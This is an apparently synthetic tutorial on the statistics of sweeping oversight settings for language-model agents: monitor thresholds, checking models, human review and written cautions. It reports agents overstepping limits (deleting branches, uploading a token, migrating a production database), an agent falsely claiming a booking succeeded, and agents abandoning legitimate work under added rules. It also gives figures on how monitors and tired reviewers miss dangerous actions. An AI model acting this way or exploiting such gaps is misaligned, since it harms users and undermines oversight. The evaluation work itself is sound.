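# Designing and Analysing Sweeps of Safety Settings for Language Model Agents

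## What a sweep of safety settings is

A sweep of safety settings is an experiment in which an evaluator runs an AI agent many times under several combinations of oversight settings, such as how readily a check stops an action, which model does the checking, and how much of the work a person looks at. The evaluator counts how often something harmful happens under each combination, then uses the counts to compare the combinations or pick one. Statisticians call such a setting a factor and its possible values levels, and most of the methods come from the statistical field of experimental design. Comparing combinations is difficult because an agent behaves differently each time it runs, every run costs money, and harm is usually the less common result, so the counts are small and vary a good deal by chance.

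### What an agent does, and where oversight enters

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software around it, called the scaffold. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a login bug reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs the tests, repeating these steps until it judges the work done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can propagate and compound, because each step depends on the result of the last and the agent changes its surroundings as it goes. One attempt at one task is a run. After the run, a scorer, which may be a program, a model or a person, labels it harmful or harmless. The scorer has to check what happened rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent can end with the message that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

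The harms are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's incident log for its coding agent, Claude Code: the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to migrate a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help and went further than the user wanted.

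Developers can add oversight at four points. Limits on tools come first because they hold whatever the agent tries. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no network access and runs inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these limits and the policy on when the agent must stop and ask as separate layers. The second point is a check before an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, another model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. The third is escalation to a person, which happens in auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The fourth is a written caution in the text that the agent reads before it starts.

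These layers handle very different numbers of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. A reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied 7, and after 3 of those denials the agent stopped to ask the user.

Most of this is adjustable. A Codex user can have the agent ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask, and can choose whether a person or a reviewing model answers. Other adjustments are made inside the oversight system. Auto mode's fast first filter had a false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the oversight stops or escalates) of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions. Adding a slower second stage to re-examine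 whatever the filter flagged cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

### The running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A software company has a coding agent whose risky actions pass through a gate. A checking model gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the alert threshold, the gate holds the action and escalates it to a person, who approves or rejects it. The person reads some of the escalated actions in full and decides the others from one-line summaries. The company can change four settings, each with two levels.

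| Setting | Starting level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| A: alert threshold | lenient (escalate at 80 or above) | strict (escalate at 50 or above) |
| B: model that scores actions | small | large |
| C: share of escalated actions a person reads in full | a quarter | all |
| D: written caution in the agent's instructions | absent | present |

A configuration assigns one level to each setting, so four two-level settings make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. The harm rate is the probability that the agent carries out at least one harmful action during a run; actions the gate stops in time do not count. The starting configuration has a harm rate of 10%, and each run costs $5.

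A harm rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. A rate of 10% would be alarming in everyday use, but published rates are much higher because evaluators choose tasks that tempt the agent to cause harm. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted one adversarial instruction in each of 328 office-style cases and ran every case once under 20 configurations, each pairing a scaffold with a language model. Of the 6,560 runs in this sweep, 68% were unsafe. The price of a run also varies widely, and some real runs cost cents.

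Each of the four settings probably matters, but how much is uncertain. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a gate of nearly this design on 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A threshold of 10 escalated 88% of the safe actions and a threshold of 35 escalated 26%, so A strongly affects the number of false alarms. Replacing the small scoring model with a larger one reduced a summary measure of error only slightly, from 0.373 to 0.351, and Turan warns that a difference of that size may lie within the disagreement over which actions are risky at all.

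The evidence on setting C concerns how well people review repeated permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer would, and Anthropic has an interest in the automated check that did better. Still, the decline within a session suggests that A and C may not act separately, since a strict threshold gives the person more to review. Turan simulated this interaction with a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 reviews and then tires. Escalating 64% of actions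 let 42% of the dangerous ones through, and escalating everything let 57% through. Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. If reviewers do tire this way, the result of testing A alone will hold only for the level of C used in the test.

### Harm rate and task completion

A gate that stops every action reduces the harm rate to zero but also prevents the agent from completing its task. A sweep therefore needs to measure at least two outcomes, the harm rate and the share of runs in which the agent completes its task, because a change that improves one can worsen the other.

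Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a gate in which a model forecasts the consequences of each action and sends back those that look unsafe. On digital office tasks, the gate raised the safety score of an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash from 64.41 to 74.50 out of 100, but lowered its completion score from 85.69 to 77.26. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the safety score rose less, from 69.51 to 72.20, and the completion score did not fall. The trade-off between safety and useful work therefore has to be measured for each agent. Running with the gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text in which models are billed) as running without it, so the price of a run depends on the configuration too.

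Written cautions, the counterpart of setting D, show the same tension. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) distilled 15 conditional rules from past failures of coding agents and added them to the instructions of Claude Code, which ran on a small model at about 16 cents a run. They ran each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task had one step designed to provoke misbehaviour. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, but the share in which the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work rose from 0% to 19.3%. The labellers could see which runs had the rules, which may have biased some judgements, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 42 points.

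An evaluator also cannot infer that a run was safe from the fact that the agent completed it. In the sweep by Zhou and colleagues, agents completed 93.7% of the 6,560 runs, and 4,344 runs were both complete and unsafe.

### What fifty runs can tell

Suppose the company's evaluator runs the starting configuration 50 times, for $250, and the scorer marks 5 runs as harmful. The measured harm rate is 5/50, or 10%. This happens to match the true rate, but the evaluator can't know that. Another 50 runs might easily give 3 or 8 harmful runs.

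The standard error measures this as the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent runs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many runs. Here, 200 runs would cost $1,000 and reduce the error to 2.1 points.

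A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of true rates that are compatible with the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, the procedure for computing a 95% interval would capture the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, which here gives 1.7% to 18.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that intervals computed this way are too narrow when samples are small. Even with 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely at the extremes. With no harms in 50 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point at 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to be harmless.

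They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 5 harms in 50 runs, the interval goes from 4.3% to 21.4%. If the true rate were 4.3%, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the measured 10% would be about two standard errors too high. If it were 21.4%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and the measured 10% would be about two standard errors too low. So $250 of runs puts the agent's rate of harm somewhere between one run in 23 and one run in 5. For no harms in 50 runs, the interval reaches up to 7.1%, and that upper limit is much more useful to know than the measured rate of zero.

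The same arithmetic applies to published figures. The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's gate comes from 52 real actions. If about nine got through, the Wilson interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

Now the evaluator changes setting A to strict, runs the agent another 50 times, and counts 2 harms. The measured rate has fallen from 10% to 4%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting in fact made no difference. One way to calculate it is Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the seven harmful runs would have happened anyway and shuffles them at random between the two batches of 50. A split at least as lopsided as 5 to 2, in either direction, turns up in 44% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.44. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this drop is not significant. Even a split of 5 to 0 would not be,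 with a p-value of 0.056.

People often misread these quantities. A p-value of 0.44 does not mean there is a 44% chance that the strict threshold is useless, because the calculation assumes that it is. Readers do somewhat better with intervals. According to a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, they make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how sure they can be that the interval contains the true value. Many evaluations report neither p-values nor intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

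### How a sweep misleads

An evaluator can mistake noise for an effect, which is called a false positive. At the conventional 0.05 significance level, this happens in one test out of twenty when the setting does nothing. The risk is higher in a sweep because it includes several tests. If none of A, B, C and D affected harm, and the evaluator tested each independently at that level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. After a false positive, the company might pay for a larger checking model, or for a person's reading time, without making the agent any safer.

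A missed effect is the opposite error, in which the setting works but the experiment fails to show it. Suppose the strict threshold halves the harm rate from 10% to 5%. With 50 runs at each level, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 6 experiments out of 100. In 22 out of 100, the strict threshold produces at least as many harms as the lenient one, so it appears not to work. The remedy is more runs, and the experimenter has to calculate how many before the sweep. An experiment can miss a setting's drawbacks in the same way. Dai and Wang found that the agent finished the legitimate parts of its tasks in 49% of runs without the written rules and 42% with them. The p-value was 0.199, and they concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic reduction. That is correct, but their 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. A company that took "not significant"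 to mean "no reduction" could be losing the legitimate work in a sixth of its agent's runs.

The third error comes from selecting the best result. Running all sixteen configurations 50 times each costs $4,000, and an evaluator would naturally recommend the configuration with the fewest harms. Suppose again that no setting has any effect, so every configuration has a true harm rate of 10%. In about 85% of such sweeps, at least one configuration will show 2 harms or fewer, a measured rate of 4% or less. The evaluator would then report that the right settings cut harm by more than half, even though the difference was due to chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Another 50 runs of the winning configuration would contain 5 harms on average.

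## Deciding the question before the first run

An evaluator who settles the question after seeing the counts can nearly always find something to recommend. If the strict threshold made no difference overall, the evaluator might find that it reduced harm on the database tasks, or that it did so once three timed-out runs were excluded. The evaluator may make each of these choices honestly, but each adds another chance to mistake noise for an effect. Writing the choices down before the first run removes most of those chances.

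Official guidance recommends the same order of work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The draft, AI 800-2, starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then moves on to running the evaluation and reporting it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The individual practices include documenting the settings, quantifying statistical uncertainty and qualifying the claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and apparently still a draft, as NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and its list of AI news in early December contained no final version. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),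 written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, also recommends specifying the purpose before building or running anything. It does not cover tests of agents, but says many of its practices apply to them.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Suppose the company has 50 test tasks. "The harm rate" could mean the rate on exactly these 50 tasks, or the rate across all tasks of the kind they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) draws this distinction for test scores, calling performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalised accuracy". The best estimate may be the same number for both, but the uncertainty around it differs.

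Suppose the agent causes harm in half of its runs on ten of the tasks and never on the other forty, which makes 10% overall. If the question is about these 50 tasks, the only randomness is in how the agent behaves on those ten. If the question is about the wider population of tasks, the choice of tasks adds randomness too, since another sample of 50 might have included six such tasks or fourteen. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

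| Runs of each task | Error for these 50 tasks | Error for tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Repeating the same 50 tasks eventually removes nearly all the uncertainty about those tasks, but the error for the wider population of tasks never falls below 2.8 points. Only new tasks can reduce it further. For $1,000, four runs of each of 50 tasks leave an error of 3.2 points, while one run of each of 200 tasks leaves an error of 2.1 points.

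NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The same could happen with two configurations of an agent. An evaluator could repeat two tasks enough times to be confident that a strict threshold reliably prevents harm on them, and still know little about its effect on other tasks. Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals for generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question, but that method requires extra assumptions about the benchmark.

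The company is choosing settings for future work, so it needs the quantity for the wider population of tasks, although that population still consists of tempting tasks rather than everyday coding.

### Better, equivalent, or below a limit

The evaluator also has to decide what kind of claim the sweep should support. The company might want to show that the large checking model leads to less harm than the small one. It might want to show that reading a quarter of the escalated actions is as good as reading all of them, which would save a person's time. Or it might need to assure a customer that the harm rate of the chosen configuration is below 5%. Evaluators often treat "no significant difference" as evidence that two settings are equivalent or that a configuration is safe, but it supports neither claim.

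In the earlier comparison of alert thresholds, there were 5 harms in 50 runs at the lenient level and 2 in 50 at the strict one, with a p-value of 0.44. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the reduction in harm from −5 points, meaning that the strict threshold is worse, to 18 points. These results don't show that the thresholds are equivalent, because the strict one might prevent 18 harmful runs in every hundred. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, the largest difference that the company would regard as unimportant, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin in both directions. This is the idea behind a formal equivalence test. With a margin of 3 points, this interval extends beyond the margin at both ends.

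The comparison does not establish safety either. Two configurations can be equally dangerous, so the strict threshold has to meet the 5% limit by itself. Its measured rate is 4%, but its Wilson interval extends to 13.5%.

Treating a non-significant result as reassurance also rewards evaluators for running small experiments. With five runs at each level, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if one level produces at least four more harms than the other, so an evaluator who wanted to report "no significant difference" could almost always do so.

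In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran groups of five agents with a visible leader and without one, 25 times each, and scored how far the agents withdrew into private monologue. Fukui predicted that a leader would increase this withdrawal. The measured score was lower with a leader (p = 0.264), and Fukui reported the result under the heading "Reversed". But the 95% interval runs from 0.88 standard deviations lower to 0.24 higher, so the experiment establishes neither a reversal nor the absence of an effect. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) were more careful with a small null result from their tests of security agents in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. Only two of five matched pairs reached the point where an intervention could act, and all four runs in those pairs succeeded, so they concluded that the experiment provided little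 information about the intervention.

### Combining harm with usefulness

Because a sweep measures both harm and task completion, the evaluator needs a rule for weighing one against the other. One option is to assign a penalty of 1 point to each uncompleted task and *w* points to each harmful run. The table applies this rule to three invented configurations with light, medium and heavy oversight, and gives the total penalty per 100 runs.

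| Oversight | Harm rate | Tasks completed | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 5 | Cost if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 90% | **20** | 60 | 110 |
| Medium | 4% | 80% | 24 | **40** | 60 |
| Heavy | 2% | 65% | 37 | 45 | **55** |

Each configuration is best at one of the weights. The best configuration changes from light to medium when *w* passes about 1.7, and from medium to heavy when *w* passes 7.5. Extra runs would not settle which configuration is best, because these rates are already exact. An evaluator who chooses the weight after seeing the rates is in effect choosing the configuration.

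When Zhao and colleagues tested a forecasting gate with GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised safety by about 10.1 points and lowered completion by about 8.4 points. A company that valued a point of completion more than 1.2 times as much as a point of safety would have been better off without the gate.

A weighted cost makes sense when the company can measure both outcomes in the same unit, for instance if an abandoned task takes an engineer one hour to finish and a typical harmful action takes five hours to repair. It works badly when a few harms are far worse than the rest. Princeton University's comment criticises accuracy scores on the same grounds, because they count an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures. A harm rate has a milder form of this defect, so the evaluator should report irreversible harms separately.

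The alternative is to set a safety limit and choose the most useful configuration that meets it. Medium oversight wins with a limit of 5%, but heavy oversight would win at 3%, so the limit is a value judgement too. Another drawback is that a 5% limit rules out a configuration with a harm rate of 5.1%, however useful it is, and treats rates of 4.9% and 0.5% as equally acceptable. Still, a limit is probably the better default for safety settings, because managers can debate a single number before the sweep and a configuration cannot make up for excess harm by completing more tasks.

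### Which runs count

Some runs will crash, time out or end in a refusal, and how the evaluator handles them can matter as much as the choice of statistical test. Suppose that under the strict threshold, 8 of 50 runs reach the time limit while waiting for a person to approve an action, and the agent completes its task in 34 of the other 42. The completion rate is 68% if the evaluator counts the timeouts as failures and 81% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them would hide the approval delays, which are the main drawback of the strict threshold.

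Reruns can distort the results even more. An evaluator who sees a harmful run may suspect a fault in the test environment and try again. If the evaluator reran every harmful run once and kept the second result, a true harm rate of 10% would appear as about 1%.

Shao and colleagues followed rules that designers of a sweep could copy. Before their main experiment, they froze a manifest, a file that listed every planned run with its task, model, limits and experimental condition. Their software generated and stored the order of the runs in advance, and stopped if anyone had altered the fixed content. It recorded each run in an append-only ledger, so it could add entries but not overwrite old ones. The researchers separated infrastructure failures, in which their own software broke down, from task failures, in which the agent ran normally but did not finish. They kept infrastructure failures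 in the record and did not rerun them.

Of 276 planned runs, 7 failed because of the same software fault. Five were in one condition, two in another and none in the third, so quietly replacing or dropping them could have biased the comparison. The plan did not cover runs cut short by a fault. Shao and colleagues wrote a clarification before examining the outcomes, left those runs out of the main analysis, and reported how far the missing results could have changed the answer. They included the rule in the plan for their next experiment.

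The International Network's guidance is less strict and allows evaluators to rerun affected parts of an evaluation if they document the problem. That is reasonable for an obvious bug, provided that whoever orders the rerun has not seen whether the run was harmful. Failures that the configuration itself causes are harder to handle. If the large checking model is slow and the agent times out waiting for it, users would experience the same timeout, so it belongs in the results.

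### Confirmatory and exploratory analyses

A sweep of four settings allows many tests, including four main effects and six interactions between pairs of settings for each outcome and type of task. The evaluator should name as confirmatory the few tests that the sweep is meant to perform, and correct their p-values for the number of confirmatory tests. The rest are exploratory and can only suggest what to test next. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) follows this approach. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, to a named group of primary tests, and gives uncorrected p-values for the analyses it labels exploratory.

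Exploratory findings need to be tested on fresh data because small early samples can mislead. In a pilot by Shao and colleagues, agents reached a checkpoint in 4 of 5 runs with an irrelevant message and in 2 of 5 without one. In the main experiment the difference reversed, and the rates were 65% with the message and 73% without it. Shao and colleagues had kept the pilot's results out of the main analysis.

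Pre-registration means fixing the objectives and the analysis before collecting data, usually by depositing a dated plan where others can read it. It prevents the evaluator from presenting a lucky exploratory result as a planned test, provided somebody compares the report with the plan. It doesn't fix a poor scorer or too few runs. It also doesn't remove the winner's curse, since an evaluator can register a plan to pick the lowest of sixteen measured rates and then follow it.

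The date of registration also matters. Fukui registered a plan on 15 March 2026, one day after finishing data collection for the first part of the study and while the second part was still running. Fukui describes the registration as partially retrospective and says that quantitative analysis began only afterwards. Readers can check the date, but they have to take Fukui's word that the results had not shaped the hypotheses. This registration is weaker than one made before the first run, but disclosing its timing is much better than letting readers assume the plan came first.

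An evaluator has to set aside tasks for the final evaluation before the first run, because they cannot unsee a task. Choosing a configuration is a form of tuning, and the International Network's guidance describes tuning on the same data that supply the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point. The company reserves more, since showing that a harm rate is low takes many runs.

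### A plan for the running example

The company's evaluator writes the plan below and gives a dated copy to a colleague outside the team. The plan, like the rest of the example, is invented.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose one of the sixteen configurations for the coding agent. |
| Quantity | The harm rate across tempting coding tasks like those in the test set. The sweep does not estimate the rate in everyday work. |
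| Harmful run | Any run in which the agent carries out at least one harmful action, even if it later crashes or times out. The scorer does not know the configuration. The report lists irreversible harms one by one. |
| Usefulness | The share of valid runs in which the agent completes its task. |
| Rule for choosing | The highest completion rate among configurations with an estimated harm rate below the safety limit of 5%. |
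| Confirmatory tests | Whether A, B, C and D each change the harm rate, and whether the effect of A depends on C, with a correction for five tests. |
| Equivalence | The company will call two levels of a setting equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within 3 points of zero. |
| Exploratory analyses | All other interactions, the false alarm rate, and results by type of task. |
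| Timeouts and refusals | Both count as valid runs without completion. |
| Infrastructure failures | They stay in the ledger without a rerun. The main analysis omits them unless a harmful action came first, and a second analysis counts them all as harmful. |
| Order of runs | Software shuffles the full list of runs and stores the order before the sweep starts. |
| Confirmation runs | The evaluator draws a third of the tasks by lot and uses them only to test the chosen configuration against the 5% limit. |
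| Still to fix | The number of runs and the configurations to include. The evaluator will set both after a pilot, whose runs do not enter the analysis. |

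## Measuring the noise in runs, machines and scorers

The company will choose the number of runs after a pilot has measured the noise. The pilot, like the rest of the example, is invented. The agent attempts 50 tasks under the starting configuration, once on each of four days, in shuffled order. None of the tasks come from the third reserved for confirmation. The 200 runs cost $1,000. Two engineers read every transcript and label each run harmful or harmless, and an automatic scorer labels the same runs separately. The engineers find 20 harmful runs, or 10%, with 4, 6, 3 and 7 on the four days.

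The differences between days could come from the agent's own randomness, the machines or the date. The daily counts also don't measure the error from the choice of tasks or from the scorer's mistakes.

### Repeated runs of the same task

A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so an agent can take a different path each time it attempts a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on coding agents. They ran each of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times under twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are), for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing had changed between repeats. Each rate was an average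 over 500 tasks, and with only 50 tasks the same randomness would spread the rates about three times as widely.

For one model at its usual temperature, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token. In another pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched one file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other solved the task.

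That pair ran at temperature 0, at which the model always takes the most probable token, so every run should in theory be identical. But success rates varied about as much as at the usual settings. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When traffic changes, the rounding changes, and occasionally this makes a different token the most probable one. The company sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. After its engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, although in a speed test their best version took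 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who uses a provider's servers can't make that change, and even if they could, the agent's tools and network connections would still vary.

Even if runs were identical, they would show the evaluator only one of the many paths that users will meet, and not how typical it was. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's ability. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The company should therefore test at the temperature it will use in deployment and measure the randomness with repeats.

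The run-to-run error of one day's harm rate is better estimated from the variation within each task than from the spread of the four daily rates. Those rates have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, but four numbers give a poor estimate of a spread. If a task has *c* harmful runs out of *r*, its variance is *c*(*r* − *c*)/(*r*(*r* − 1)). The average over all 50 tasks is the within-task variance, here 0.047. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a run-to-run error of 3.1 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats. The variance of the estimate based on whole-run scores was about 500 times as large as that of the estimate based on individual questions.

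### Differences between tasks

The 20 harmful runs in the pilot come from only nine of the 50 tasks, and the agent caused harm in all four runs of one task. The intraclass correlation measures this clustering as the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. It is 0 when every task has the same risk and 1 when each task always gives the same result.

To find the between-task variance, the evaluator starts with the variance of the 50 tasks' measured harm rates, which is 0.056. Part of that is noise, because each rate is an average over only four runs. Subtracting the within-task variance, 0.047, divided by four leaves a between-task variance of 0.044. The intraclass correlation is then 0.044/(0.044 + 0.047), or about 0.49.

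Published values of the correlation vary widely. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, reports values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, whose questions need reasoning and tools, and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES, whose questions need facts from several documents. Agents ran 64 times per question. For planning a sweep, the correlation is more useful as a guide to how many tasks to use than as a test of reliability, which is how the paper uses it, treating values below 0.5 as poor. Small pilots can overstate the correlation. On the hardest GAIA questions, the paper's estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Much of that fall is probably due to the paper's formula, which omits the subtraction above.

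With *n* tasks and *r* runs of each, the variance of the measured harm rate is

between-task variance/*n* + within-task variance/(*nr*).

For the pilot, this gives a standard error of 3.4 points. When the total number of runs, *nr*, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides them between tasks and repeats. This is why 200 tasks run once gave a smaller error than 50 tasks run four times in the earlier example.

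However, new tasks cost money to write and check. If a new task costs *t* and a run costs *d*, the best number of runs per task is √((*t*/*d*) × (within-task variance/between-task variance)). At $100 per task and $5 per run, this comes to about 4.6, so the company should run each task four or five times before paying for a new one. Once the tasks exist, it should run each one once before repeating any.

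Repeating runs helps more when the evaluator compares two configurations on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel, leaving mainly differences in the size of the effect between tasks. Suppose the strict threshold halves the risk of harm on ten tasks, from 50% to 25%, and changes nothing on the other forty, where the agent never causes harm. The within-task variance of the difference is then 0.0875, almost nine times the between-task variance of 0.01. Running each of the 50 tasks once under each threshold gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points for the difference, and four runs per task under each threshold reduce it to 2.5 points. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of models on the same questions, where randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. Those comparisons measured only whether answers were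 correct, so the pattern may not hold for harm.

### Overdispersion

An evaluator who treated the pilot as 200 independent runs would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 3.4. The 2.1 figure comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that every run has the same 10% chance of harm. The table compares the pilot with the binomial model's predictions.

| Harmful runs out of four | Tasks in the pilot | Binomial prediction | Beta-binomial prediction |
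|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 32.8 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The pilot has more tasks at both extremes than the binomial model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. The beta-binomial model accounts for this by giving each task its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One parameter sets the average rate and another sets how widely the tasks spread around it. The second is equivalent to the intraclass correlation, and it multiplies the variance by 1 + (*r* − 1) × the correlation. In the pilot this factor is about 2.5, so the 200 runs carry about as much information about the wider population of tasks as 80 runs on 80 different tasks.

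Allowing for task difficulty does not always remove the problem. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* modelled each task's difficulty and each agent's ability, but a beta-binomial version of the model still fitted the results much better. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reports the same for repeated passes over the same code. An evaluator can therefore rank configurations correctly and still be too confident about the differences between them.

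### Machines and dates

Coding agents install packages and run programs, so the computer they work on affects what they can do. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

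Raising the limit to three times the recommended level reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large packages, and success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where five times the memory raised success by 1.54 points.

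Anthropic measured success rather than harm, but harm could depend on resources too. An agent that runs out of memory early never gets as far as migrating the production database, so a tight limit might make a configuration look safer than it is. If the company ran the large checking model on the same machine as the agent, it could mistake the effect of the agent having less memory for the effect of a better checker. Every configuration should have the same resources, and the report should state them.

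Conditions also change over time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure the effect. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

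If the company ran every lenient configuration in the first week and every strict one in the second, it could not separate the effects of the threshold and the date. Suppose an update between the two weeks raises the harm rate from 10% to 14% and the threshold does nothing. The strict threshold would appear to add 4 percentage points to the harm rate. If the runs were shuffled, about half of each threshold's runs would come before the update, and both thresholds would show a harm rate near 12%. The evaluator can improve on simple shuffling by dividing the sweep into blocks, such as days, and running every configuration equally often in each block.

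The pilot's four days show no clear drift. Run-to-run randomness alone would give the daily counts a standard deviation of about 1.5 harmful runs, and the observed value is 1.8. A test for differences between the days gives a p-value of 0.23. However, four days are too few to rule out a change of several points.

### Comparing a configuration with itself

A null test measures the noise from runs, machines and scorers together. The evaluator enters the same configuration in the sweep under two names and analyses the two as if they were different. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. If each copy has a 10% harm rate and gets 50 runs on separate tasks, the difference between them has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a 6-point gap between two real configurations would be unremarkable.

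Kaplan included null tests in a study of how training on bad advice changes the behaviour of two small models. Each of 40 versions of these models answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 8, the analysis would have been missing a source of variation.

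A single null test can reveal only large faults, because even a badly designed analysis will usually pass once. Apart from their settings, the two copies also have to differ in the same ways as the real configurations do. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, the results varied by up to about 3 points. A null test that ran both copies side by side on one server would not have detected this variation, so the company should spread the copies across its machines and days.

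### Errors by the scorer

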